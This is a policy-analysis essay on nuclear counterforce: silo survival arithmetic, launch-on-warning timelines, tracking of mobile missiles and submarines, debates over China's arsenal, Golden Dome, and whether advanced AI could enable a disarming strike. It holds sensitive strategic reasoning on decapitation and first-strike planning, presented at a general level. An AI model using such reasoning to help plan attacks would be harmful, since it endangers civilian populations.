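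Cruise missiles are also slow. A Tomahawk would need nearly two hours to fly its full range of 1,600 kilometers, which gives the victim time to detect a large attack and react. Faster weapons may remove that protection. In *The Counter-Silo Capabilities of Conventional Prompt Strike Weapons*, Sanchez (2025) studied hypersonic gliders, which rockets accelerate to more than five times the speed of sound before they glide to their targets. Sanchez finds that American gliders could destroy silos about as well as nuclear missiles if they are as accurate as their designers intend. The United States has argued that the gliders fell outside the limits of New START, the US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear forces. Sanchez thinks that unrestricted programs are likely to undermine stability between the great powers. Ryan Snyder doubts that faster missiles are necessarily more destabilizing than slow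 ones.

A conventional attack on silos would let a government try to disarm a rival without being the first to use nuclear weapons. That could matter because Ludvik finds that governments that considered destroying another state's nuclear arsenal in past crises strongly preferred to use conventional weapons. But the victim might not care whether conventional or nuclear weapons had destroyed its missiles.

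### Uncertainty and launch on warning

The figure of two surviving silos out of 200 is an average, and an attacker who wants to avoid all retaliation has to destroy every one. If each silo has a 99 percent chance of destruction, the chance that none survives is only 13 percent. A third warhead for each silo raises it to 82 percent. The number of silos makes a large difference:

| Silos | Average survivors, two warheads each | Chance that none survives, two warheads each | Chance that none survives, three warheads each |
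|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 61% | 95% |
| 200 | 2 | 13% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 10 | under 0.01% | 37% |

Lieber and Press warn about arms reductions for this reason. An arsenal of 50 silo-based missiles is much easier to eliminate than one of 1,000. An agreement that also cuts the attacker's warheads would offset some of this added vulnerability, but Lieber and Press reply that it would still allow conventional missiles, missile defenses and anti-submarine forces to grow while the number of targets shrinks.

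The table also assumes that warheads fail independently, but many things could make them fail together. *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* (Leitenberg 1985, reissued by the University of Maryland in 2026) covers these constraints in detail, including unreliable missiles, fratricide and bias, an error that shifts every warhead in the same direction. In the example with a miss distance of 94 meters, a mistake in the guidance data that moved every warhead 100 meters to one side would cut each warhead's chance of destroying a silo from 90 to about 72 percent. The number of silos that survive two warheads would rise from two to about 16. A third warhead would help less than expected because it would have the same error.

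Leitenberg surveyed more than 40 models of nuclear exchanges between the superpowers. He concluded that most reported estimates of a Soviet attack had greatly exaggerated American losses, and that the results of an American attack on the Soviet Union were just as unclear. His data are four decades old, and missiles have become so much more accurate that his conclusions about silos don't apply directly today. The results of an attack are still uncertain, though, because no country has ever fired hundreds of missiles at once, and planners have to infer how an attack would go from tests of single missiles.

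Critics have also questioned how new the problem is. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas responded to Lieber and Press's article, and Lieber and Press replied. According to Snyder's 2024 study of the history of silo vulnerability, American officials worried about it throughout the 1970s but in the end mostly did nothing, because both superpowers' silos were vulnerable and silos were only one part of each arsenal. Snyder sees the threat from nuclear missiles as mostly unchanged since then, although accuracy has continued to improve. This history is a good reason to doubt that vulnerable silos alone would end mutual vulnerability. However, Snyder's view understates the change in submarine warheads, which in 1985 made up a large part of the American arsenal and could do little against silos.

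All of these calculations assume that the victim does not launch its missiles on warning. Wright and Fetter (2026), in *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems*, set out how this would work in the United States, where doctrine allows launch on warning only if both satellites and radars have detected the attack. They compare an ordinary long-range missile with an orbital weapon, which enters a low orbit and drops out of it before going all the way around the Earth:

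| Event | Ordinary missile | Orbital weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Officials notify the president | 4–9 minutes | 4–9 minutes |
| Radars confirm the attack | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Warheads explode | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |

An attack with ordinary missiles leaves a president about 20 minutes after radar confirmation to decide on a launch and have it carried out. An attack with orbital weapons would leave about five, and radars could not predict the targets accurately until the last two or three minutes. Wright and Fetter still think there would be time to respond, so an attacker could not be sure of escaping retaliation. Orbital weapons are also an inefficient way to attack silos, because a missile can deliver only a third to a half of its normal load of warheads this way.

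Wright and Fetter are more concerned about an attack on the people who would order retaliation. They write that destroying a large part of the American arsenal is "extremely difficult to imagine," but there are few important command centers. Five warheads, or ten to allow for failures, might be enough to strike the White House, the Pentagon, the main backup bunker and the bases of the two most important airborne command posts. If an attacker disguised orbital weapons as satellites, leaders could have only a few minutes' warning. Wright and Fetter expect a government to consider such an attack only if it thought a nuclear attack on itself was likely. They propose moving the president or potential successors to a safe place early in a severe crisis.

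### Finding missiles that move

Mobile launchers and submarines are harder to target than silos because the attacker has to find nearly all of them at about the same time.

Lieber and Press acknowledge that finding mobile missiles is still a major challenge. During the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's. But Lieber and Press argue that the United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, can monitor an area persistently, and can send data to commanders much faster. In their 2017 article, they modeled how well such sensors could cover North Korea's roads. Ludvik points out that they acknowledged in a footnote that the results do not apply directly to Russia or China, which are much larger. Plesch (2024) calls 30 years of progress in tracking revolutionary, but also lists the concealment of mobile missiles among the remaining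 obstacles to a conventional disarming strike.

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) also questions the North Korean case. It notes that Lieber and Press assumed satellites would pass over the roads every 24 minutes and drones would help by watching from a distance. It doubts that this would be enough to track launchers whose crews use deception and concealment.

Suppose a launcher travels at 40 kilometers an hour, and a nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within two kilometers. In the 24 minutes between satellite passes, the launcher can go 16 kilometers. If it stays on one road but could have gone either way, the attacker needs eight warheads to cover the 32 kilometers where it might be. If side roads let it go in any direction, it could be anywhere in an area of about 800 square kilometers, which would take at least 64 warheads to cover. The launcher can also keep moving while the attacking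 missile is in flight, so the attacker would need more warheads.

Continuous tracking would make a mobile launcher easier to destroy. If a drone followed the launcher and the attacking missile took ten minutes to arrive, the launcher could move less than seven kilometers, and four warheads would cover that stretch of road. One warhead might be enough if the missile could receive updates in flight. Persistent surveillance therefore matters more than the sharpness of any single image. But drones over enemy territory are exposed to air defenses, and their presence might warn the target country.

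A country can also protect its missiles with decoys. If 50 real launchers travel among 150 convincing decoys, the attacker has to track and destroy all 200 vehicles or risk leaving real missiles intact. The decoys' success depends on whether the attacker's sensors can distinguish them from real launchers. Advances in AI could make decoys easier to detect, but could also help design better ones.

Submarines are even harder to destroy. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding and sinking each one in the opening hours of a war. The attacker would sink 9.5 on average, but if the searches are independent, its chance of sinking all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. One surviving submarine can carry scores of warheads. If its retaliation would do the attacker 1,000 units of damage, then by the inequality used for Brodie's argument,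 the attack makes sense only for a prize worth at least about 670 units. To have a 99 percent chance of sinking all ten, the attacker would need a 99.9 percent chance against each.

By this calculation, large navies are much safer than small ones. Britain and France usually have only one or two missile submarines on patrol. If only one is at sea, an attacker with a 95 percent chance of destroying each submarine has the same chance of eliminating the whole force at sea, and the prize needed to justify an attack falls from 670 to about 53.

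The assumption of independence is also doubtful here, and dropping it helps the attacker. If a new sensor could detect every submarine of a certain type, the 95 percent would be the chance that the sensor works at all, and the attacker would have nearly that chance of finding all ten together. A navy that relies on one design and one method of hiding is more vulnerable to such a breakthrough than its number of submarines suggests. This is one reason governments that can afford it also keep silos, mobile launchers or bombers, which a breakthrough against submarines would not affect.

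Public evidence on today's submarines is poor. Lieber and Press point out that the United States could at times trail every deployed Soviet missile submarine during the Cold War, which shows that submarines are not inherently invulnerable. But Ludvik objects that the current abilities of submarines and the forces that hunt them are secret, so the Cold War cases show how vulnerable submarines have been and could be, but not how vulnerable they are now. The Soviet submarines were also noisier than modern ones. A large, quiet submarine force is probably still the best protection against a first strike, but how long that will last is much less certain.

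### How threatened states respond

A country that sees its forces becoming vulnerable can act to protect them before they become useless. Lieber and Press wrote in 2016 that with enough time and motivation many countries could greatly increase the survivability of their forces. In the 2017 brief they say that arsenals "can be deployed in a manner that protects them from disarming strikes." Their disagreement with defenders of mutual vulnerability is therefore largely about how much the protection costs and who can pay for it. Jervis's claim that a rival can always restore its second strike cheaply was weak on the same point.

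One cheap response is to dig more silos than there are missiles. If a country secretly moves 200 missiles among 600 silos, an attacker who wants to hit each silo with two warheads needs 1,200 warheads instead of 400. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, so such an attack would use more than three-quarters of a force that size. China has been building silos at three sites deep in its interior, which are harder for cruise missiles to reach. Whether or not China intends it, each new silo adds a target that an American attack would have to destroy.

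Other responses protect the warheads after launch. Orbital weapons can fly at an altitude of about 120 kilometers, too low for the interceptors that currently defend the United States against long-range missiles, but they reduce the payload a missile can carry. Wright and Fetter calculate that if an orbital attack delivers a third as many warheads as an ordinary attack but all of them get through, it is better only when the country expects fewer than a third of its ordinary warheads to penetrate the defense. They think other countermeasures, which any state able to build long-range nuclear missiles could develop, may be a better choice. Wright and Fetter expect orbital weapons to strengthen deterrence to the extent that they make retaliation more certain, but a country could also use them to attack command centers with very little warning.

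Russia's Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile with a very long range, creates a similar ambiguity. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) treats it partly as a hedge against future missile defenses, since it could approach from unexpected directions and fly low for a long time. By the logic of mutual vulnerability, a weapon that preserves Russia's ability to retaliate is stabilizing. But if Russia launched the missile early in a crisis to keep it from being destroyed on the ground, the United States could interpret the launch as either a warning to stop or preparation for an attack.

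Weaker states face a more immediate danger. Ludvik expects great powers to be able to keep highly survivable forces if they are willing to pay for them, though he expects Britain and France to have more difficulty than the United States or Russia. North Korea is in the worst position, with a small arsenal, a small territory and an enemy with the best sensors in the world. But the survivability of small arsenals has been in doubt before. Stronger enemies have considered attacking them in several crises, none of which ended in a disarming strike. Ludvik attributes this to conventional deterrence, alliances, norms and geography, among other factors. North Korea, for example, has long been able to shell Seoul with artillery. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* adds that even a low probability of one weapon surviving and reaching its target may be enough to deter an attack.

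That may be true when a government is deciding in peacetime whether to attack, but it is less reassuring in a conventional war that a nuclear-armed state is losing. Lieber and Press argue that such a state may threaten or use nuclear weapons to force a ceasefire, and that its opponent would then be strongly tempted to disarm it first. The weaker state will expect this. In *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, which draws on joint work with Lieber, Press warns that nuclear states may take risky steps to protect their arsenals during crises and wars. A government that fears a disarming strike can send its launchers into the field, give commanders authority to fire, or prepare to launch on warning. Each step makes the arsenal harder to destroy but also gives the stronger side a reason to think that an attack is coming.

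## Why nuclear rivals kept trying to escape vulnerability

By the late 1960s, American officials generally believed that neither superpower could disarm the other. By Jervis's reasoning, the arms race should then have wound down, because more missiles could not make either side safer, but it continued for another two decades. *The Revolution that Failed* (Green 2020) describes how far American policy strayed from the theory's recommendations. The United States bought missiles accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos, periodically revived plans to protect its own population, and worked on command systems for fighting a long nuclear war. It also spent the 1970s negotiating arms control with Moscow, which should have been easy if neither side had anything to gain by competing. Apart from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the talks mostly produced caps at very high numbers.

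### Mistakes, technology and politics

Jervis and Glaser thought the leaders were wrong. Jervis argued in the 1980s that American officials kept treating nuclear weapons like ordinary ones, as if the side with more and better arms would win. Others blamed domestic politics, arguing that the military services wanted bigger budgets and hawkish politicians helped them. There is good evidence for part of this. In the *Book Review Roundtable* on Green's book, the political scientist Scott Sagan describes a 1974 directive that told planners to include the option of not attacking Soviet cities, so that Moscow would have a reason to spare American ones. In the 1980s, General Lee Butler and a Defense Department official, Franklin Miller, discovered that military planners had defined "city" in a way that meant Soviet cities would have burned anyway.

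Green accepts this account but draws the opposite conclusion from it. The military was attached to a single plan for an all-out attack, which is close to what the theory of the nuclear revolution predicts. Civilian leaders wanted options for fighting a limited nuclear war, and the military deflected and delayed their requests. Green also looked for signs that arms manufacturers had swayed the White House or Congress and found little. Whether or not the competition was a mistake, the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations each chose it deliberately.

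*The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (Lieber and Press 2020) argues that leaders had sound reasons to doubt that nuclear stalemate was secure. A government cannot be sure how much retaliation its enemy would find unacceptable, or which of its own forces new sensors and guidance systems will expose to attack. Lieber and Press also think that deterring a conventional invasion takes more than the ability to retaliate as a last resort. For much of the Cold War, the Western allies in Europe expected to lose a conventional war, so they wanted nuclear weapons they could use first.

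Green makes the stronger claim that competing could serve political ends even if stalemate held. Jervis expected the defender of the status quo to have the advantage in a crisis, but Green points out that both sides may think they are the defender, as over Berlin during the Cold War or Taiwan today. In the earlier example of resolve, a state that would lose 100 by backing down and 1,000 in a nuclear war would accept up to a 10 percent risk of nuclear war. If both sides face those stakes, neither can count on the other to yield.

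Mistaken beliefs can also give a country an advantage. A leader who wrongly thinks that shelters and missile defenses would hold the country's losses to 300 will run a risk of up to 33 percent, and an opponent who understands the situation correctly will have to give way first. A government therefore has reason to worry about what its rival believes, whatever the true balance. According to Sagan, Green quotes a 1975 American intelligence estimate that the Soviets probably expected civil defense to save enough officials to keep the Soviet Union going as a nation.

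Green thinks American leaders also asked which kind of arms race their political system could run well. They doubted that Congress and the public would support a long race to build more weapons than a command economy, but they trusted American technology. So they used arms control to cap the number of launchers and left themselves free to improve accuracy and add warheads. This reasoning explains the terms of the 1972 agreements better than the theory that Washington failed to understand the bomb.

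Sagan objects that Jervis and Glaser were giving governments advice, not predicting what they would do, and knew that Washington was ignoring that advice. Green replies that the advice still implies a prediction, because if it is correct, leaders have no rational alternative, and only something irrational can explain why they depart from it. This is a fair reply, but Green's documents are better evidence of what American officials hoped to gain than of whether they gained it, which depended on how Soviet leaders responded. Green also concedes that his theory only partly explains McNamara, who gave up some competitive programs in the 1960s and eventually pursued arms control much as Jervis would have wanted.

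In *Nuclear Reactions* (2021), Mark Bell argues that nuclear weapons make many foreign policies easier and that states choose among them according to their circumstances. A nuclear-armed state might become more aggressive in an old dispute, take on new aims, act without its ally's permission, strengthen its own allies, stand firm under pressure, or feel safe enough to compromise. Bell finds that Britain, which relied on American protection, became more willing to act independently and support its allies once it could deliver nuclear weapons, while South Africa, which had a war on its border, became more aggressive in Angola. If Bell is right, there is no reason to expect rivalry to fade once a state is safe from invasion, since safety also frees it to do other things.

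Gavin (2020), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, argues that American strategy sought much more than deterrence. Washington wanted to stop other countries, including its friends, from acquiring nuclear weapons. It promised to use American nuclear forces to protect allies, a policy called extended deterrence, and in the 1970s it also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up weapons programs. The United States needed only a secure second strike to deter an attack on itself, but for West Germans and South Koreans to feel safe without a bomb, they had to believe it would start a nuclear war on their behalf.

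Jasen Castillo, another contributor to the roundtable, thinks the arms race would have been much less intense if the United States had not tried to protect Europe with nuclear weapons. He gives the example of the SS-20, a Soviet missile aimed at Europe. American officials first concluded that it posed no new threat because NATO had other nuclear forces to counter it, but allies, particularly West Germany, persuaded them that it needed an urgent response. Protecting allies seems to me the strongest single reason the United States sought an advantage, though whether it could get one depended on technology.

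### Hunting submarines and mobile missiles

The view that American leaders misunderstood nuclear weapons is right only if the stalemate was as solid as Jervis believed. Long and Green (2015) argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that Soviet retaliatory forces were far more vulnerable than most scholars thought. The US Navy laid lines of microphones on the sea floor that picked up the noise of Soviet submarines on their way to patrol, so attack submarines could follow them. In 1969 the USS *Lapon* trailed a Soviet missile submarine for 47 days. The United States also tapped undersea Soviet naval communications cables.

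Mobile missiles were harder to target. Long and Green describe American efforts to find them by combining satellite images with intercepted communications. A launcher travels with support vehicles, and its crew must coordinate halts, fueling and rest, and report to headquarters at least occasionally. Each message gives a listener a chance to locate the group or learn its habits.

The evidence is incomplete because much of the work was secret. Trailing submarines in peacetime is also easier than sinking all of them at once. The Soviets adapted by keeping many of their missile submarines in protected waters near home. Sagan thinks this change made the Cold War safer in one respect, because missiles fired from farther away would have given American bombers and command aircraft more time to take off. Green replies that the older Soviet submarines that threatened those bombers never stopped patrolling.

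Green does not think the United States escaped stalemate, though he thinks it came close. Castillo concludes, uneasily, that it might have avoided McNamara's level of destruction but would still have suffered terribly. He calls this "mutually assured retaliation" and thinks it could be more dangerous in a crisis than mutual assured destruction, because striking first would reduce the attacker's losses somewhat and both sides would know it. The tracking programs weaken the charge that American policy was irrational, but they do not show that anyone could have won a nuclear war.

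### Whether to accept vulnerability to China

In 2015 China had about 45 missiles that could reach American cities, so its arsenal was a much easier target than the Soviet one had been. Glaser and Fetter asked whether Washington should try to keep its ability to limit the damage from a Chinese attack. That would mean destroying Chinese missiles and command systems and intercepting whatever survived. An American policy review in 2010 had left the question open, which made Chinese experts suspicious.

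They concluded that the United States should give up on damage limitation, partly because China was deploying mobile missiles that could eventually erase the American advantage. But they put more weight on how little the advantage was worth. American and allied conventional forces, especially Japan's, should be able to stop China from winning a major war in the region, and the chance that such a war would turn nuclear would add to deterrence even without damage limitation. They weighed this small benefit against the danger that China, afraid of losing its missiles, would use some of them early. They also expected the effort to fuel an arms race, worsen relations and cost a great deal of money. If the United States gave it up, both countries could have the forces they needed at the same time, and the competition should taper off.

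*The Limits of Damage Limitation* (Green, Long and colleagues, 2017) is an exchange of letters in which Green and Long, and separately Kroenig, criticize Glaser and Fetter's article, and Glaser and Fetter reply.

Green and Long accused Glaser and Fetter of overlooking how an attacker could respond to China's countermeasures. They argued that if China built decoys, sensors that see many wavelengths might tell them from real launchers. Launchers hidden in mountains would be easy targets as they climbed slowly on the few, steep roads, and an attacker who found the entrances to tunnels could trap the launchers inside. Green and Long also doubted that Chinese crews could keep radio silence for weeks, or fire from unsurveyed sites if a war disrupted satellite navigation.

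Green and Long expected politics to add to China's difficulties. Every nuclear state has to balance preventing unauthorized launches against ensuring that authorized ones happen. They thought an authoritarian government that feared unrest or disloyal officers would favor tight control, and so would avoid giving commanders authority to fire or preparing to launch on warning. The Soviet Union, for example, had required at least three members of its high command to authorize a launch.

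Glaser and Fetter agreed that countermeasures invite further countermeasures, but argued that China was richer and more technically capable, relative to the United States, than the Soviet Union had ever been, and that it was wishful thinking to expect China not to use that capacity. This is a judgment about which side would win a long arms race, which neither side of the debate could prove in 2017.

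Green and Long argued that damage limitation matters most when a country protects someone else. Suppose China would lose 100 by backing down over Taiwan, the United States would lose 30, and each would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. China would accept up to a 10 percent risk of nuclear war, and the United States only 3 percent. To match China, the United States would have to cut its wartime losses from 1,000 to 300. Cutting them to 900 would raise its limit only to 3.3 percent.

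Green and Long added that the protection need not be certain, because China only has to believe the United States has some chance of limiting the damage. But in the same example, a one-in-five chance of holding losses to 300 leaves an average loss of 860, and the limit rises only to 3.5 percent. This supports Glaser and Fetter's reply that the bargaining advantage will be small if the United States stays very vulnerable. The example assumes leaders weigh average losses, though, and a Chinese government unsure of American judgment might yield even to a small advantage.

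Green and Long also saw a contradiction in the case against damage limitation. If American threats already deter China from using a few nuclear weapons, they asked, why would a threat to its arsenal push it to use them early? Glaser and Fetter replied that China would probably hold back in most wars, but might not in a war over something it valued enormously, and a vulnerable arsenal would give it a reason to use nuclear weapons sooner. They thought such a war was extremely unlikely except over Taiwan.

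Kroenig objected to drawing any threshold. He thought even a modest reduction in damage was valuable because any president would want to save as many Americans as possible. He proposed that the United States stay well ahead of China in numbers while accepting that China would always be able to retaliate to some extent. He also argued that superiority deters threats, since no nuclear-armed state had ever made a militarized demand of a state with a stronger nuclear arsenal.

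Glaser and Fetter answered that saving lives in a ruined country is worth less than saving them in a functioning one, and that the attempt might make war more likely. A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the second point. If damage limitation prevents a given share of the harm, this is how much more likely nuclear war can become before the benefit disappears:

| Share of the damage prevented | Increase in the probability of war that cancels the benefit |
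|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 50% | 100% (twice as likely) |
| 90% | 900% (ten times as likely) |

Preventing a tenth of the damage is not worth making war even slightly more likely, but preventing nine-tenths could justify a great deal of tension. This is why Glaser and Fetter can favor damage limitation against a very small arsenal and oppose it against China's. Kroenig would reply that superiority makes war less likely, and if he is right, preventing even a tenth of the damage is a gain. The two sides disagree most about whether fear of an American advantage would make China cautious or hasty.

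### What China built

Glaser and Fetter cited a forecast that China would have slightly more than 100 intercontinental missiles by 2030. It passed that number years early. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate a total of about 620 warheads. Their count of long-range forces, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, comes to this:

| Chinese long-range forces, 2026 | Launchers | Warheads |
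|---|---|---|
| Older liquid-fueled missiles | 23 | 71 |
| Road-mobile missiles | 132 | 188 |
| Missiles for the new silo fields | 320 | about 150 so far |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 72 | 72 |

The first two rows alone contain 155 launchers. The number of missiles in the new silos is less certain. According to the Pentagon's December 2025 report, more than 100 of them hold missiles, but Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, writes that his team had not found enough evidence in commercial satellite images to confirm this. If the Pentagon is right, China has at least 255 intercontinental missiles in place, about two and a half times the 2030 forecast.

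The change makes damage limitation harder. Analysts commonly compare warheads of different sizes by raising each one's yield in megatons to the two-thirds power, because the area a blast destroys grows more slowly than its energy. By that measure, the 409 land-based warheads in the table could destroy about as much area as 255 one-megaton weapons, assuming the largest are all about 4.5 megatons. If 40 one-megaton weapons are enough to kill a fifth of Americans, as the estimates from the 1980s suggested, the United States would have to stop about 84 percent of China's land-based warheads to keep deaths below that level. In 2015 it would have had to stop between about 10 and 55 percent.

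So the forecast was too low, but the error supports Glaser and Fetter's conclusion that China could outpace American damage limitation. China is also acquiring the ability to fire before incoming warheads land, which Green and Long thought such a government would avoid. According to Korda, the Pentagon reports that Chinese satellites can detect a missile launch within 90 seconds and alert a command center within three or four minutes, which is probably early enough. But Kristensen and colleagues think China normally keeps most of its warheads in storage and had perhaps 34 on missiles in January 2026, though they are very unsure of that figure. Keeping warheads in storage looks like the preference for tight control that Green and Long predicted. China would be much weaker in a surprise attack than the table suggests, but it might not be after weeks of crisis, when it could have had time to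 load more warheads.

The slow filling of the silos is also evidence against the most alarming accounts of how fast China is moving toward parity. The Pentagon judged that China produced warheads more slowly in 2024 than before, although it still expected China to have more than 1,000 by 2030. *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026) reports that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute thinks China may be deploying more of its existing warheads.

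### Golden Dome and the end of New START

The United States has begun Golden Dome, a program to defend its territory against missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited defenses of national territory until the United States withdrew in 2002. The program's most ambitious part would place interceptors in orbit to hit missiles soon after launch. Scoles notes in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* that nothing like this exists yet.

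An interceptor in low orbit circles the Earth in about an hour and a half and can reach a rising missile only if it is nearby during the few minutes when the missile's engines are burning. At any given moment, nearly all of the interceptors are too far from a given launch site to stop a missile. Wilkins (2026), in *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome*, reports an American Physical Society estimate that stopping one modern solid-fueled missile could take at least 1,600 interceptors in orbit. He also reports an American Enterprise Institute scenario in which $6 trillion buys as many as 85,400 interceptors.

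By those estimates, the United States could stop about 53 solid-fueled missiles launched at the same time from the same area, at roughly $113 billion per missile. Even if each Chinese missile and silo cost $200 million, the United States would have to spend more than $500 to offset each dollar China spent. This ratio is rough because the two estimates rest on different assumptions, but even if it were 100 times too high, the defense would still cost more than the missiles it stopped. Lamb and Grego (2026) conclude, as their title states, that *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*. Much cheaper interceptors would change the calculation.

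The official estimates are lower, at $185 billion from the Pentagon and $1.2 trillion from the Congressional Budget Office, according to Bureaucracy Times' *A Missile Shield for All Americans, Subject to Classification* (2026). Part of the gap may reflect different ideas of what the system is for. Its aims include stopping attacks on national leaders and attacks by smaller states, as the headline of Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) indicates. A defense of command centers would help the United States retaliate, and under Jervis's theory, Russia and China have little reason to object to that. But they cannot know whether the program will stop there. In May 2026 Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin jointly condemned it, as Gulf Today (2026) reported, a week after Xi had hosted President Trump in Beijing.

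Limits on offensive forces have gone too. New START expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without caps for the first time in more than half a century (Associated Press, *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China*, 2026). The podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake agreement to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* (2026) reported that there was no dialogue. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, and Washington had said it wanted a better agreement that included China. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

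China has consistently refused to join three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller. In November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should fight one. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks. The three governments evidently accept Jervis's central claim but do not agree on what follows from it.

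A third large arsenal makes restraint harder even if nobody is aggressive. If American planners want two warheads for each of China's 320 new silos, they need 640, about 41 percent of the number New START allowed. If the United States adds that many so that it can still cover its Russian targets, Russia would face 640 more warheads that could just as easily hit its own silos. The pressure comes from the American wish to target silos, so a government that accepted vulnerability would not feel it. Green similarly advises anyone who wants to avoid a new arms race to consider the number of Chinese missiles only if it threatens the survival of American forces, and he thinks it does not.

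### Security dilemma or rival ambitions

Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, makes the best case that China is reacting to fear. He draws on Chinese-language sources to argue that Beijing has always sized its force against its main enemy. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union. Once China could strike back at Soviet cities, it stopped building up its force and producing material for bombs, although it had almost no ability to hit the United States. After 2011 Chinese leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary, and they set the scale of the new force during military reforms in 2015 and 2016. Zhang thinks their chief concern was whether their missiles would survive American counterforce strikes and get through American defenses. If he is right, the forecast that Glaser and Fetter cited was becoming obsolete in the year they cited it.

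Official Chinese statements fit this account, though a government would probably make them even if the account were wrong. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) describes a November 2025 policy paper in which Beijing said it keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires. The policy paper accused Washington of deliberately blurring the line between missile defense and offense, and it did not acknowledge China's build-up.

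Other evidence suggests wider aims. Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy whose view Semafor summarized in May 2026, thinks China built up its arsenal largely because Beijing believed its apparent weakness was inviting American assertiveness and wanted to shake American confidence in US dominance. A 2024 Carnegie Endowment study examined whether China still has the limited goal of a stable nuclear relationship with the United States. The Pentagon also thinks China is seeking warheads of less than 10 kilotons, smaller than the Hiroshima bomb, and Korda notes that the Pentagon considers two precise regional missiles well suited to carry them. Such weapons would do little to protect a retaliatory force but would be useful for deterring or fighting a war near China, most obviously over Taiwan.

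American motives are also mixed. Defense Priorities' *Raising the minimum* explains that the United States threatens to answer a conventional attack on its allies with nuclear weapons, and that this threat is believable only if the United States might disarm the enemy first. Otherwise, defending Seoul would mean risking New York. Washington may want only to protect its allies, but the forces it needs for this look to Beijing like forces for a first strike. Even weapons that pose no such threat can alarm China. Green and Long give the example of a regional American missile defense system that Beijing took as a sign of hostile intent, even though it could not stop China's long-range missiles.

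The security dilemma, in which states content with the status quo still become rivals, fits the American and Chinese long-range arsenals fairly well. Neither country seems to want to destroy the other, but each has bought forces that made the other feel less safe. The security dilemma fits Taiwan badly, because each government thinks the other is trying to change the status quo there. This real conflict of aims gives Washington a reason to want damage limitation and Beijing a reason to deny it. Green therefore thinks a country that wants to avoid an arms race should reduce its commitments abroad. Glaser and Fetter would rely on conventional forces to defend most allies, and as Green notes, Glaser has also argued for giving up the commitment to Taiwan.

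In the 1980s, China slowed its nuclear buildup once it had a reliable second strike against the Soviet Union. If Beijing mainly wants the same ability against the United States, it should slow down again once it has it. If it keeps expanding toward American numbers, or builds many small warheads for regional use, ambition would better explain its buildup. Golden Dome makes the evidence harder to interpret, because as American defenses grew, China would have to keep building even if it only wanted to be able to retaliate.

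## Whether advanced AI could end mutual vulnerability

Glaser and Fetter thought China could outpace any American effort to disarm it, and so far it has. Their argument depends on both countries doing military research at roughly similar speeds. Advanced AI might let one of them do decades of research in a few years, which could make the other's retaliatory forces vulnerable before it had time to protect them.

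Much of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task as well as a person, and superintelligence, which would do such tasks far better. Some writers expect that the first country to build either one will dominate the rest. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, think this depends on whether nuclear deterrence survives. In a 2026 interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, they described three ways to defeat a secure second strike. A state could destroy all of its rival's weapons at once, block the order to retaliate, or intercept the weapons that survive. They expect AI to help with each but doubt it will make a disarming attack reliable.

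In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that the main obstacle to a disarming strike has always been expense rather than physics. He thinks AI could remove that obstacle by the mid-2030s.

### Finding every submarine

Missile submarines can stay submerged for months and have tens of millions of square miles of ocean to hide in. Radar works well against ships and aircraft, but seawater blocks it almost completely, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines. Only low-frequency sound travels far underwater, and the ocean distorts it. Submarines are also getting quieter as shipping makes the sea noisier. Winter-Levy points out that nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other.

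AI could help an attacker find submarines by combining weak evidence from many sensors. Sonar might pick up a faint noise, a magnetic sensor might detect a steel hull's effect on the local magnetic field, and a radar satellite might detect the slight pattern a moving submarine can leave on the surface. Suppose the attacker divides the ocean into a million squares, ten of which contain a submarine. One type of sensor detects a submarine 99 percent of the time and gives a false alarm in one empty square out of a thousand. It will produce about 1,000 false contacts along with the ten real ones. If the attacker adds a second, equally good type and counts only the squares where both detect something, about one false contact is left.

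But a real submarine now has to show up on both sensors, so the chance of finding all ten falls from 90 to 82 percent. The example assumes that the two sensors' errors are unrelated. Winter-Levy mentions a simple decoy that plays recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker, which would fool sonar but not a magnetic sensor. If a country built 200 decoys that fooled both, the attacker would have to destroy more than 200 contacts instead of about ten.

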